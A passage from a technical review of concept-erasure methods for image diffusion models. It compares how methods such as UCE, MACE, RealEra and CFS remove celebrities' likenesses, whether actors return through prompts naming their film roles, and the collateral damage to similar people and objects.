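which is the same goal as UCE's under a stricter rule about the permitted change. The exact solution has been in textbooks for decades as the Procrustes problem. One collects the current outputs in a matrix A and the wanted outputs in a matrix B, factors BAᵀ into UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition, and sets P = UVᵀ. With many targets, OCE drops the one-to-one matching. It treats the targets as one subspace and pushes it away from directions at right angles to the anchors.

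The rotation acts on outputs, so in principle it can reach more prompts than UCE. If P turns the direction for Ford's face into something else, it does so for every prompt that uses that direction, including "Indiana Jones". However, a rotation preserves all angles, so it can't move "Harrison Ford" exactly onto "a person" and also leave "a person" where it was, because two different outputs would have to become the same. Recasting a character requires a precise edit, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that OCE is less suitable for precise editing because its results can land between concepts instead of matching the anchor.

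They also reran older methods on the task of erasing 100 celebrities by name:

| Method | Year | Time to erase 100 celebrities | Erased celebrities still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | – | – | 99.2% |
| ESD | 2023 | 1,800 s | 18.8% |
| UCE | 2023 | 2.1 s | 58.7% |
| MACE | 2024 | 1,800 s | 8.0% |
| SPEED | 2025 | 5.0 s | 5.2% |
| OCE | 2026 | 4.3 s | 3.4% |

SPEED's time doesn't include preparing its preservation list. The two newest methods are the most thorough and take seconds, while ESD and MACE take half an hour. UCE is still the fastest. But this test, like the test of MACE, measures how well the methods erase a name.

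Work in 2026 also addressed erasure requests that arrive one at a time, as they would if actors objected individually. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, found that repeated closed-form edits interfere with one another. After 100 edits, the older methods produced noise for Tom Cruise instead of a generic portrait, which a celebrity detector would still count as a success. Their method, CEASE, prevents any edit from altering the shared anchor and steers each new edit away from the main directions of earlier ones. After 100 successive erasures with CEASE, the detector recognised 3.5% of the erased celebrities, down from 88.0% before editing. *Empty SPACE* (2026) extends UCE differently, by repeating the closed-form update to obtain a matrix that is mostly zeros.

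### Suppressing features while the model runs

Sparse autoencoders offer a finer unit than a whole embedding. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, train one on the text encoder of a diffusion model. To erase a person, their method:

1. finds the features that the words of the name activate most strongly,
2. removes from this list any feature that a set of retained concepts also activates,
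3. multiplies the activations of the remaining features by a chosen factor whenever the model encodes a prompt.

The method uses the autoencoder's reconstruction error to determine whether a prompt contains a target. If it doesn't, the method passes the original embedding through unchanged.

For an actor's roles, the second step has the same problem as in the worked example. If Ford and Indiana Jones share a feature for Ford's face, and Indiana Jones is among the retained concepts, the method takes that feature off the list and does not erase the face. If Indiana Jones is not among the retained concepts, the erasure affects him only if his name activates Ford's features. Shivam and colleagues found that such features are active mainly at the words of a celebrity's name, which gives some reason to doubt that it does. And if the link between the role and the face is in the image network, changing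 Ford's features in the text encoder cannot break it.

*SAeUron* (2025) applies its autoencoder to the activations of the image network itself, which slows generation by about 10%. These activations seem a better place to look for a face because they reflect the picture in progress as well as the prompt. But the method depends heavily on the quality of the autoencoder, and it erases concepts less accurately if the autoencoder never saw them in training. *SAEmnesia* (2025) addresses another problem, that one concept may be spread over several features, by training the autoencoder with labels to tie concepts to features more closely. A developer who wanted to recast Indiana Jones would need features that separate his face from his costume, but training with a label like "Indiana Jones" would encourage features that combine them.

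### Names and likenesses as targets

A likeness-level target is a recognisable face, whatever prompt produces it, while a name-level target is only a piece of text. A developer can cover more of those prompts by adding the role's name and descriptions of the character to the list of targets, or by extending the erasure to nearby embeddings, as Liu and colleagues' RealEra does. But redirecting these added targets to "a person" also removes the character, and no list can include every possible description.

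Some newer work depends less on names. *PIU* (2026) deals with image models that take a person's identity as a separate input, and it writes UCE's formula so that the target can be any conditioning embedding. A developer could then erase a numerical description of Ford's face instead of the words "Harrison Ford". That would block a user who supplies the face directly, but "Indiana Jones" is a text input and would need a separate edit.

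Training with a reward is more promising for likenesses because a reward can in principle depend on the finished picture. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as reward optimisation for flow-matching models, which predict a velocity (the direction in which to move a noisy latent) instead of the noise. To recast Indiana Jones, a developer could penalise any resemblance to Ford that a face-recognition network detects and reward pictures that viewers still identify as Indiana Jones, without listing every prompt that produces Ford's likeness.

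The older methods vary in how well they carry over to current generators. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) includes a baseline that applies ESD's training rule to velocities. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works for any model with linear cross-attention projections, but MACE depends on the schedule of a diffusion model and doesn't work for models that generate images token by token. Sun and colleagues applied OCE to FLUX.1, a newer model without separate cross-attention layers, by editing some of its embedding layers instead. Their celebrity example was Elon Musk, whose face the public associates with his own name rather than a role.

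## Erasure tests: people who return through their roles

Liu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could still produce a portrait of Tom Cruise after an earlier method had erased him from the model. They used the prompt "A still of Mission Impossible" instead of asking for Cruise by name, which is how a developer would normally check the erasure. They call this concept residue, meaning that an erased concept still appears when the prompt names something associated with it. Their experiments are useful evidence on live-action characters because three of their test prompts name a film role.

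### Five people and five indirect prompts

The team erased five celebrities and wrote one prompt for each that pointed to the person without using the name:

- Tom Cruise: "A still of Ethan Hunt in Mission Impossible"
- Jennifer Lawrence: "A still of Katniss Everdeen in the Hunger Games"
- Leonardo DiCaprio: "A still of Jack in Titanic(1997)"
- Elon Musk: "The founder of SpaceX and OpenAI"
- Mariah Carey: a reference to her Guinness World Records title, "Songbird Supreme"

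The GIPHY detector then measured how often the erased person appeared, and the table shows the results for the three film roles. The last column shows how often the detector still recognised other celebrities when the model was prompted with their own names after Lawrence was erased.

| Method | Cruise from "Ethan Hunt" | Lawrence from "Katniss Everdeen" | DiCaprio from "Jack" | Other celebrities |
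|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 82.1% | 1.0% | 97.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | 5.0% | 48.2% | 0.5% | 79.4% |
| MACE | 5.1% | 26.0% | 0% | 95.5% |
| RealEra | 5.1% | 11.6% | 0% | 92.1% |
| ESD | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 49.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 74.4% |
| UCE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76.8% |

RealEra is the team's own method. Ablating Concepts trains a model to respond to the target's name as it would to the anchor. Safe Latent Diffusion steers each picture away from the target during generation, without changing the model's weights.

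The first row shows that an unedited model links some roles to a face far more strongly than others. "Katniss Everdeen" produced Lawrence in about four out of five pictures, while "Jack" almost never produced DiCaprio. The names may explain much of this difference. Hardly anyone except Lawrence appears in photographs captioned "Katniss Everdeen", but Jack is a common name and "Titanic" is also the name of a ship.

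DiCaprio's prompt therefore can't test erasure, because even a method that did nothing would score 1%. Carey's prompt has the same problem, since the unedited model drew her in 0.7% of pictures. The MACE version drew her in 2.2%, an increase that is presumably noise.

Liu and colleagues combine three measurements into one score, the harmonic mean

H = 3 / (1/(1 − E) + 1/S + 1/(1 − G))

where E is the share of pictures that still show the erased person when the prompt uses the name, S is the share of other celebrities' pictures that the detector still recognises, and G is the share that show the erased person when the prompt is indirect. MACE beats RealEra on this score for four of the five people. The exception is Lawrence, for whom RealEra has the best score of any method. The case for RealEra on actors thus depends mostly on Katniss. For Cruise, the paper's leading example, it did no better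 than MACE.

UCE, the closed-form edit from 2023, scored 0% on all five indirect prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that earlier methods don't solve the problem. It is also better than the previous section's two-number example would suggest, in which erasing the actor's name left 72% of the face in the role prompt. UCE did make other celebrities harder to recognise, but it didn't simply ruin every face. Their recognition rate fell only from 97% to 77%, while Lawrence's rate for Katniss fell from 82% to zero. Perhaps the Katniss prompt overlaps with Lawrence's name more than the example assumed, or perhaps a face at 72% strength already looks like someone else.

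However, a score of zero doesn't show that Katniss survived, because the detector only identifies real people. The counts may also leave out pictures without a detectable face. The team generated 200 portraits for each erased person, so every percentage should be a multiple of 0.5, but many are not. If those pictures were dropped, a method that turned most Katniss stills into empty forests would be scored only on the few that showed a face.

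### Erasing the neighbourhood of a name

RealEra tries to remove concept residue by erasing a region around the name instead of the name alone:

1. Take the embedding e of the name and draw a random vector v.
2. Move from e towards v by a random distance r, which gives the point e + r(v − e)/‖v − e‖.
3. Keep the point only if its cosine similarity to e falls between two thresholds.
4. Redirect the points that remain to a small area around the anchor. Sending them all to exactly the same place damaged the pictures.
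5. Sample more points further out and keep the model's output for them unchanged.

A closed-form edit applies these changes, and a LoRA adapter then trains on the name and on its perturbed copies in alternate steps.

In the car test, erasing the neighbours removed most of the cars that synonyms still produced, and protecting the more distant points repaired most of the damage to other objects. Without the neighbours, adding the adapter to the closed-form edit lowered the rate at which synonyms produced cars only from 22.7% to 22.2%. The gain from erasing the neighbours is large enough to take seriously, although the paper gives two different rates for the unedited model, 75.9% and 92.7%.

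The neighbourhood of an actor's name may not include the actor's roles. RealEra picks its directions at random, without using any information about a role such as Tom Cruise's Ethan Hunt. Each word's embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, and in a space that large a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular one, with a typical cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.04. A point sampled near "Tom Cruise" is therefore more like a noisy version of that name than a step towards "Ethan Hunt".

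*A Concept is More Than a Word* added random noise to the embedding of a prompt for a church. At a noise ratio of 0.3, a classifier still had "church" among its top five guesses for 91% of the pictures, and at 0.5 for 54%. A concept evidently occupies a region of the embedding space rather than a single point. Erasing that region should remove synonyms, which tend to have similar embeddings, but it will remove a role only if the role's embedding is already close to that of the actor's name. This would explain why RealEra did so well on cars and no better than MACE on Ethan Hunt. It doesn't explain the improvement on Katniss, unless the embedding of her name is closer to Lawrence's than Hunt's is to Tom Cruise's.

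Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no standard definition of an associated concept and that the scope of an erasure is hard to control. For an actor, the associated concepts might be a list of roles, but someone would still have to decide whether to include cameos.

### Styles, objects and a plumber

Erasure also leaves residue in concepts unrelated to actors. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) used SPM, an adapter-based method, to erase "Van Gogh style" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced a picture in his style. The famous painting seems to act like a famous role, bringing back a style the prompt doesn't mention. That style is appropriate if the prompt refers to *The Starry Night*, but the prompt could also mean any painting of a starry night, for which another style would be just as correct.

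To test this more widely, they applied 11 erasure methods to 18 targets. For most targets, a language model wrote prompts that suggested the target without naming it, and revised them up to five times in search of one that made the unedited model draw the target. This step would have flagged the *Titanic* prompt. The score for each erased model is

M₂ = λ cos(original picture, new picture)

where λ is 0 if the target is still present and 1 otherwise, and the cosine compares the two pictures' embeddings. A high score requires the target to be gone and the rest of the picture to be much the same. A score like this would suit an actor who wants to be removed from a role, because a picture of Katniss should ideally change only in its face. The forest and the bow could keep the similarity high even if she no longer looked like Katniss, though, so it would need a separate check on the character.

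Van Gogh's style was very hard to remove by this measure, and seven of the 11 methods scored exactly zero. Emma Watson was easier to remove, with scores between 0.40 and 0.67, which suggests that she was usually absent. For Donald Trump, three methods scored below 0.02 and the other eight scored at least 0.58. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that celebrity erasure is generally robust to rephrasing, with Trump as the exception. Of their four celebrities, only Watson is an actor known mainly for film roles, and her scores don't show whether any prompt suggested Hermione Granger, her role in the *Harry Potter* films.

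Ordinary words can bring an erased concept back. *SELECT* gives the example of a model that has had "blood" erased but may still draw bloodstains when a prompt contains "red", "wound" and "stain". To predict such returns, its method asks a language model what people associate with the target, then estimates how strongly each candidate anchor suggests the same words. It rejects anchors with too much overlap. For Tom Cruise, the list would probably include *Mission: Impossible*, so the method might reject another action star as an anchor.

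Across nine objects, animals and characters, 44.1% of synonym prompts still produced the target when the anchor was a general one, compared with 7.6% when it was chosen this way. For Spider-Man, the share fell from 33.3% to 0.7%. The celebrity test in *SELECT* has no equivalent measurement. Its combined score covers only erased and retained celebrities.

The most detailed test of indirect prompts concerns Mario, Nintendo's video-game plumber. *A Concept is More Than a Word* argues that a single keyword defines a concept too narrowly. Its remedy, Diversified Unlearning, trains on the name in many contexts. To erase the actor Henry Cavill, for instance, it redirects "Henry Cavill waving" to "a man waving", and does the same for other everyday actions. For UCE, which has no such training, the method mixes a tiny amount of related phrases into the name's embedding.

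The researchers tested the erasure of Mario with 1,000 pictures at five levels of prompt complexity:

- Level 0: Mario's name in a simple prompt
- Level 1: Mario doing something, such as fighting
- Level 2: Mario doing something with an object
- Level 3: Mario with another character, such as Princess Peach
- Level 4: a description of a short Italian plumber with a red hat, moustache, blue overalls and white gloves, in a Nintendo style, without the name

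A vision-language model then rated how clearly Mario appeared, and the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Each cell below gives the score for the ordinary method, then for the diversified version. AP, AGE and ACE are fine-tuning methods from 2024 and 2025.

| Method | Level 0 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.6 → 8.4 | 17.3 → 33.1 | 77.3 → 84.6 |
| ESD | 9.8 → 0.5 | 17.9 → 6.0 | 48.5 → 59.1 |
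| AP | 6.1 → 3.3 | 15.1 → 5.1 | 38.1 → 33.8 |
| AGE | 7.4 → 3.9 | 11.9 → 6.9 | 15.4 → 9.4 |
| ACE | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1.4 → 5.3 |

At Level 4, diversification helped AP and AGE but made the other three methods worse. This isn't very surprising, because the extra training prompts all contain Mario's name and the Level 4 prompt does not. Including Princess Peach also partly restored Mario. With UCE, ESD and AP, his score was much higher at Level 3 than when he appeared alone, even though both prompts named him.

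UCE removed Lawrence completely from pictures of Katniss but left Mario almost intact when the prompt described him. These results are less contradictory than they look, because the Level 4 prompt spells out most of what makes Mario recognisable, and a model with no training images of him could score well by following the description. A prompt can't describe Jennifer Lawrence's face as fully, so if a model draws her for "Katniss Everdeen", the face must come from what it has learned about that name or the film. The Mario results are therefore much stronger evidence about drawn characters than about performers.

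### Celebrities and characters in separate tests

*A Concept is More Than a Word* also tests the erasure of ten celebrities, including Cavill, Johnny Depp, Angelina Jolie and Tom Hiddleston, with 2,000 prompts at eight difficulty levels. The harder levels add scenery and camera angles but keep the celebrity's name. At Level 4, where the Mario prompts omit his name, a Cavill prompt still names "Henry Cavill" and describes him jogging across a bridge at dawn. The test includes no prompts for Cavill's Superman, Depp's Jack Sparrow or Hiddleston's Loki.

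The same paper contains most of what a test of roles would need. It erases Jolie in its celebrity experiment, and Maleficent, whom she played in two Disney films, is among the characters that should survive the erasure of Mario. Chris Evans is on the list of celebrities to preserve, and Captain America, his best-known role, is on the list of characters to preserve. But these lists belong to separate experiments, so the model with Jolie erased was never prompted for a picture of Maleficent.

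Other papers divide their targets in similar ways. Fuchi and Takagi put Emma Watson under celebrities and Iron Man under copyrighted content. The examples in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) name the erased actors and put them in everyday scenes, with Bill Murray reading on a couch and Paul Walker standing on a beach. *GrOCE* (2025) illustrates erasing a superhero with the prompt "Batman in the city". MACE included Harrison Ford among the hundred people it erased at once, but as the previous section explained, its prompts all used the celebrities' names.

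There are practical reasons for this. Tian and colleagues chose 50 celebrities to erase and 100 to preserve, all of whom the GIPHY detector identifies with over 99% accuracy. For them, a drop in recognition almost certainly comes from the erasure. Role prompts are much less reliable, as Ethan Hunt's 20.7% shows. Still, a researcher could keep only the roles that reliably produce the actor's face, much as Fuchi and Takagi looked for indirect prompts that work on the unedited model.

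Testing by name may also hide a problem with the training images. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* erases a concept using reference images as well as text, and it reports that parts of some objects survived. It suggests that the text doesn't reliably evoke those parts, so they never appear in the reference images and the method doesn't learn to remove them. An actor's appearance in a role could survive for the same reason. Images generated from "Johnny Depp" may rarely show him in Jack Sparrow's beads and eyeliner, so a method that learns from them might miss that version of his face.

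An erased face can also come back without any role. *A Concept is More Than a Word* tested an attack that adds noise while the model generates a picture. On the ten erased celebrities, the resemblance score under attack was 39.6 for AP and 14.9 for its diversified version. In an example with Margot Robbie, both versions seemed to work under normal prompting. AP had evidently stopped her name from producing her face without removing the face from the model.

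Nearly all of these results come from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, tested erasure on FLUX.1 [dev], a newer flow-matching model. Their method trains a copy of the model to reduce

max(0, d₊ − η d₋)

where d₊ is the distance between the copy's prediction for the target and the original model's prediction for the anchor, d₋ is the distance between the copy's and the original's predictions for the target, and η sets the strength of the push away from the target. Training takes under a minute and a half for one person or character. Afterwards, a classifier recognised Albert Einstein in one picture out of 100 and Angela Merkel in none. In separate runs, it recognised the cartoon characters Stitch in none and Son Goku in one.

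So erasing a person by name works on at least one newer model. But the public knows Einstein and Merkel as themselves, so the results for them are weak evidence of how erasure would work for an actor who is famous for a role. Grebe and colleagues also leave testing deliberate attempts to get around the erasure to future work.

A studio would want the opposite test, in which a developer erases the character and then checks the actor. Mario, Stitch and Son Goku don't suit this test because they don't have a performer's face. Iron Man is better because Robert Downey Jr. played him in a long series of films and often appeared without the helmet. Fuchi and Takagi erased Iron Man, but they checked for damage with captions of everyday scenes from a standard dataset, so they couldn't tell whether the model still draws Downey correctly.

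Katniss is the obvious role to try recasting, because the unedited model nearly always gives her Lawrence's face. The pictures on which UCE scored 0% would be an easy place to start. They may already show Katniss with a stranger's face, or not show Katniss at all.

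## Erasure tests: damage to similar people and characters

Erasing one person can change how a model draws other people. When UCE removed Jennifer Lawrence, it also made other celebrities harder to recognise. A developer who grants one actor's request to be erased doesn't want to spoil other actors' likenesses, and a studio that wants one character removed may still want the model to draw the rest of the cast. The concept most closely tied to an actor is often a character the actor has played, and it isn't obvious how much of that character should change when the actor is erased.

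### Words close to an erased celebrity

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their targets included ten celebrities and ten drawn or animated characters. They call one of their measures "pinpoint-ness", and it works as follows:

1. Find the 100 words in WordNet, a large database of English words, that CLIP rates as closest to the target.
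2. After the erasure, generate ten pictures for each word from the prompt "a photo of" that word.
3. Calculate the share of pictures that show what the word names.

The table gives the averages for the ten celebrities. Receler trains a small add-on network to do the erasing. Selective Amnesia penalises changes to the weights that matter most for other concepts.

| Method | Erased celebrity still appears | Pinpoint-ness |
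|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 0.698 |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.696 |
| Ablating Concepts | 2.2% | 0.676 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 1.2% | 0.563 |
| MACE | 0.2% | 0.469 |
| ESD | 8.5% | 0.384 |
| Receler | 0.8% | 0.337 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2% | 0.127 |

(The benchmark's main table has the pinpoint-ness scores for celebrities and artistic styles the wrong way round. These figures come from its results for each person.)

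Selective Amnesia did the most damage, even though it includes a penalty meant to prevent it and needed about 476 hours of computing per target. UCE took a few seconds and has an almost perfect score, but the score mostly covers ordinary words, not faces. The words near Taylor Swift include "rapper" and "prince", and the score doesn't drop if the model now draws a different rapper. Liu and colleagues tested for particular celebrities and did find damage from UCE.

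A few of the nearby words do name people. The unedited model drew Hillary Clinton in eight pictures out of ten. With Swift erased, the UCE version still drew Clinton in eight, and the MACE version drew her in one.

The results for characters show the trade-off more clearly. Before any erasure, nine out of ten pictures of Minnie Mouse showed her. After UCE, ESD, Receler or MACE erased Mickey Mouse, none did. Safe Latent Diffusion and Ablating Concepts kept Minnie in eight and nine out of ten pictures, respectively, but Mickey still appeared in 53% and 46% of the pictures prompted to show him, down from 84%. None of these methods effectively removed Mickey while preserving Minnie.

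Erasing Pikachu, the yellow Pokémon character, also affected how models drew bananas. The unedited model drew a recognisable banana in eight pictures out of ten, the version edited with ESD in two, and the version edited with Receler in one. In the example Moon and colleagues show, the version edited with MACE drew a banana in the wrong colour. If a shared colour is enough to cause this, erasing Indiana Jones could plausibly damage a model's drawings of fedoras and whips.

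The benchmark also checks whether the rest of a prompt still appears in the image after a person is erased. One prompt puts Ariana Grande in front of a city skyline with a hot air balloon, and a vision-language model checks for the skyline and the balloon. On such prompts for celebrities, the unedited model scored 0.555, compared with 0.576 after erasure with UCE and 0.470 with Receler. The small gain with UCE may only mean that the model had one fewer thing to draw. An actor who wants their likeness erased but a role left intact would need a similar test, but one that also checks for details the prompt doesn't name, such as the hat in an image of "Indiana Jones".

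### Sub-concepts and leaking attributes

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a more systematic test in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, using 79 everyday objects from 11 categories, such as vehicles and furniture. They combined each object with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red wooden car", which gave 5,056 prompts, and generated four pictures per prompt with each of six erasure methods. The test leaves out people, so its results apply to actors only by analogy.

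One of the three side effects it measures is damage to concepts that should survive the erasure. CLIP recognised these concepts in 92% of the unedited model's pictures, but in only 67% after erasure with UCE and 53% to 58% after erasure with the other methods. Concepts closer to the target were damaged more. For instance, after "blue couch" was erased, the models could no longer draw a blue chair.

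Erasure can also be evaded by naming a member of the erased category. Erasing "vehicle" should also remove cars and bicycles, but the edited models still drew them. In seven of the 11 categories, every method left the erased category recognisable in more than 80% of pictures when the prompt named a member of it. If a studio erased "superhero" from a model, a prompt for Iron Man would probably still produce a recognisable superhero.

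The last is attribute leakage, in which a property of the erased object moves to something else in the picture. Given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, an edited model left out the bench and drew a wooden bird. The unedited model made such mistakes in 35% of pictures, but the rate rose to 52% with UCE and 57–61% with the other methods. If a developer erased Indiana Jones, a model prompted to draw him in a brown fedora beside a friend might therefore put the hat on the friend, though the study did not test this.

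Saha and colleagues also found that erasing an object's variants one after another worked better than erasing them all at once. Some models still generated couches after an attempt to remove all 63 variants of "couch" together. Erasing an actor's roles one by one might therefore work better too, but Wu and colleagues found that successive closed-form edits interfere with each other, so the order and number of edits would need testing.

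Two other projects from 2025 address the same kind of damage. *EraseBench*, by Amara and colleagues, measures how erasure degrades concepts that look similar to the target or paraphrase it, such as "cat" and "kitten". FADE, by Thakral and colleagues, defines a neighbourhood of related concepts around each target and tries to preserve it during erasure. Both assume that a developer can tell in advance which concepts are at risk.

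### Whether similarity predicts the damage

Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) question that assumption in *I-CARE*. They criticise FADE for using at most four targets to test for such damage and for choosing them on the belief that only similar concepts are affected. *I-CARE* is a procedure for studying the damage, which it calls interference, not a new erasure method. To demonstrate it, they took 100 public figures from a standard face dataset and used three methods to erase each one in turn from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used every edited model to generate images of all 100 people.

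Similarity was a poor guide to which people an erasure would affect. The researchers compared people by their names' embeddings, their pictures, the model's internal activations and their recorded attributes, and none of these reliably predicted whose pictures would get worse. Some of the damage still makes intuitive sense. Erasing George W. Bush with SPARE, which retrained the model to draw a child in his place, degraded pictures of Tony Blair but not of Arnold Schwarzenegger. Bush and Blair led allied countries at the same time, and many news photographs presumably show them together. Similarity was also a poor guide for dog breeds and scenes, although scenes erased with SPARE came closest to the expected pattern. The scene most similar to the erased one was among the five most damaged in 56 of 100 cases, compared with about five expected by chance.

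An error may explain part of the weak result for people. The images from before and after each erasure should have used the same random starting points, but those of people and scenes used different ones, which added noise to every comparison. This matters most for a finding that images of more famous people were damaged more under SPARE, because it relies on comparing the two images directly.

A smaller experiment suggests that the choice of retained examples strongly affects how much erasure damages similar concepts. Benitez Pereira and colleagues erased "football field" from a model and measured the change in the CLIP score for an indoor basketball court. The score fell by 15.5 points when the model was trained to retain only scenes without sport, by 12.4 with the default mixture of scenes, and by 0.1 when the retained examples were all sports scenes. Including a few closely related scenes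 among many other examples may therefore not protect them.

Erasure occasionally seemed to help. Pictures of the Australian swimmer Ian Thorpe matched their prompt slightly better after the racing driver Michael Schumacher was erased. With 100 people and so much noise, a few such improvements are to be expected.

*I-CARE* deliberately excludes roles. It requires that perfectly erasing one entry leave every other entry unchanged, so a study can't include both "George W. Bush" and "the USA president during 9/11". The same rule would keep a study from including both Harrison Ford and Indiana Jones, a pair for which people disagree about what a perfect erasure would change.

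### Removing only what is specific to a person

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, from July 2026, starts from AdaVD, which subtracts the part of a word's value vector that lies along the target's vector t. If the target is Bruce Lee, t also contains features that all faces share, so the subtraction can damage other people's faces.

The new method is called CARE, short for Covariance-Aware Retained-subspace Erasure. It collects the value vectors of a few concepts to keep, its anchors, as the rows of a matrix B, and replaces t with the direction

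d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

where M is the number of anchors, I is the identity matrix and γ sets how much the anchors count. (These anchors are concepts to preserve, unlike the anchor concept to which other methods redirect a target.) The inverse shrinks any part of t that the anchors use heavily and leaves the rest relatively large.

A small example shows the effect. Let the first number in each vector stand for features that all faces share and the second for features specific to Bruce Lee. Bruce Lee is (1, 1), Tom Cruise is (1, 0), and so is every anchor. With γ = 0.2, the direction d is proportional to (0.17, 1), so the shared features count only a sixth as much as Lee's own. If both methods apply their subtraction at full strength, the vectors become:

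| Method | Bruce Lee | Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVD | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Covariance-aware direction | (0.81, −0.14) | (0.97, −0.16) |

AdaVD removes Lee's face completely and damages half of what Cruise shares with him. The new direction removes what is specific to Lee, keeps most of a generic face and hardly affects Cruise. In practice, AdaVD's threshold also limits the new edit to words that resemble the target.

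The results for Bruce Lee are good for both erasure and preservation of other celebrities. The CLIP score for his name fell to 18.42, compared with 20.67 for AdaVD and 30.77 before erasure, and the FID improved for all four retained celebrities. Melania Trump was harder to separate from other people. Her erasure was slightly stronger than with AdaVD, but the FID for Anne Hathaway rose from 6.52 to 6.85.

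The cartoon results are less convincing. After Snoopy was erased, Mickey Mouse's FID improved from 5.72 to 4.43, but in the supplementary results his CLIP score fell from 26.50 to 23.92, whereas AdaVD left it unchanged. These results are hard to reconcile, because the pictures apparently changed less yet matched "Mickey" less well.

The choice of anchors mattered. In a reduced test, Bruce Lee's CLIP score was 17.19 with anchors unrelated to his identity and 22.88 with related ones. The related anchors also did more damage to Cruise. According to the paper, related anchors protect part of the target itself. The same would presumably happen if a developer erased Harrison Ford with "Indiana Jones" as an anchor.

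### Concepts that appear alongside the target

A fedora often appears in pictures of Harrison Ford, though it isn't similar to him. *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) studies damage to concepts of this kind. It also uses the name CARE, but for the harmless concepts rather than for an erasure method. Its method is called ReCARE.

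Kim and colleagues' main example is nudity. Several methods that erased it also stopped the model from drawing people at all, even for the prompt "A person". Erasing Van Gogh's style removed stars, and erasing the tench, a freshwater fish, removed fresh water. To measure this, they asked the edited model for the harmless concept and had CLIP label each picture as either that concept or one of 80 unrelated objects. The share of correct labels had a correlation of 0.905 with human counts.

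ReCARE finds the concepts to protect from pictures of the target:

1. Use CLIP to find the words that best match the pictures, and keep the most frequent ones.
2. Group the words into clusters by their embeddings, then discard the cluster closest to the target and the one furthest from it.
3. Remove any remaining words that are still too similar to the target.
4. Train the model to keep its old output for the surviving words, and to move its output for the target away from the target and towards those words.

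By human counts, this preserved people, stars and fresh water much better than earlier methods did. The experiments didn't erase any named person. If the target were Harrison Ford, the procedure might find "fedora" and "whip" without anyone having to list them, and protecting those words wouldn't protect his face. "Indiana Jones" is harder to handle, because the filtering might discard the name as too close to Ford, leaving the character unprotected, or keep it, in which case the training preserves the character with Ford's face.

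### Counterfactual Feature Steering

The fullest recent test of damage to similar people accompanies a method from November 2026. Shivam and colleagues call it Counterfactual Feature Steering (CFS), and it works on a sparse autoencoder attached to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Preparation takes four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder once, which takes about two hours, on the encoder's activations for 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities. It turns the activation h at each word position into a list z of features, most of which are zero.
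2. Divide the prompts into those that name the target and those that don't.
3. Give each feature the score (m₁ − 0.1m₂)/(s₁ + s₂), where m₁ and m₂ are its average activations in prompts with and without the target's name, and s₁ and s₂ are the corresponding standard deviations. A high score means that the feature responds strongly and consistently to the target. Keep the 48 best features.
4. At each word position, subtract the average features of the other prompts, μ, from those of the target's prompts. Set everything outside the 48 features to zero and scale the result to length 1. This gives the target direction u.

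When a user enters a prompt, the method measures how far each position points towards the target,

a = max((z − μ)·u, 0)

and subtracts that amount:

z′ = z − s·a·u

where s is a strength between 0 and 1. The autoencoder's decoder is linear, so the program can convert this change directly into a change in h without reconstructing the rest of the activation.

The subtraction in CFS can't take a word's target strength below zero. Suppose two words in a prompt have target strengths of 3 and 0.5. At full strength, CFS takes both to zero, and it leaves a word at −1 unchanged. A method that always subtracts 3 would take the word at 0.5 to −2.5, far below the average for other people.

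The researchers erased two film actors (Scarlett Johansson and Bradley Cooper), two politicians (Barack Obama and Joe Biden), two technology entrepreneurs (Elon Musk and Bill Gates) and two footballers (Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo). For each target, they checked nine general prompts, such as "man in black suit", and four "adjacent" identities, all of them other public figures. Johansson's include Natalie Portman and Emma Stone, but not Black Widow, the Marvel character she played.

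The table compares the methods at full strength. Erasure is the average relative drop in CLIP score for prompts that name the target, and damage is the same measure for the adjacent and general prompts. One-Step and Concept Steerers are older steering methods that apply a fixed change.

| Method | Erasure | Damage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | 0.306 | 0.011 | 0.296 |
| ESD | 0.394 | 0.132 | 0.262 |
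| UCE | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.198 |
| SAeUron | 0.450 | 0.255 | 0.195 |
| One-Step | 0.438 | 0.337 | 0.101 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.479 | 0.447 | 0.032 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.010 | 0.025 | −0.015 |

Four methods erased more than CFS by this measure, so CFS leads because it does little damage. Comparing the methods at full strength also puts some of the others at a disadvantage. At its best setting, Concept Steerers reaches a difference of 0.279, almost as good as CFS.

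CLIP scores also respond to clothes and backgrounds, so Shivam and colleagues repeated the comparison with ArcFace. Their score subtracts the change in adjacent faces from the change in the target's face. CFS scored 0.636, UCE scored 0.543, and no other method scored more than 0.300. On this score, CFS has a fairly small advantage over UCE, a closed-form edit from 2023.

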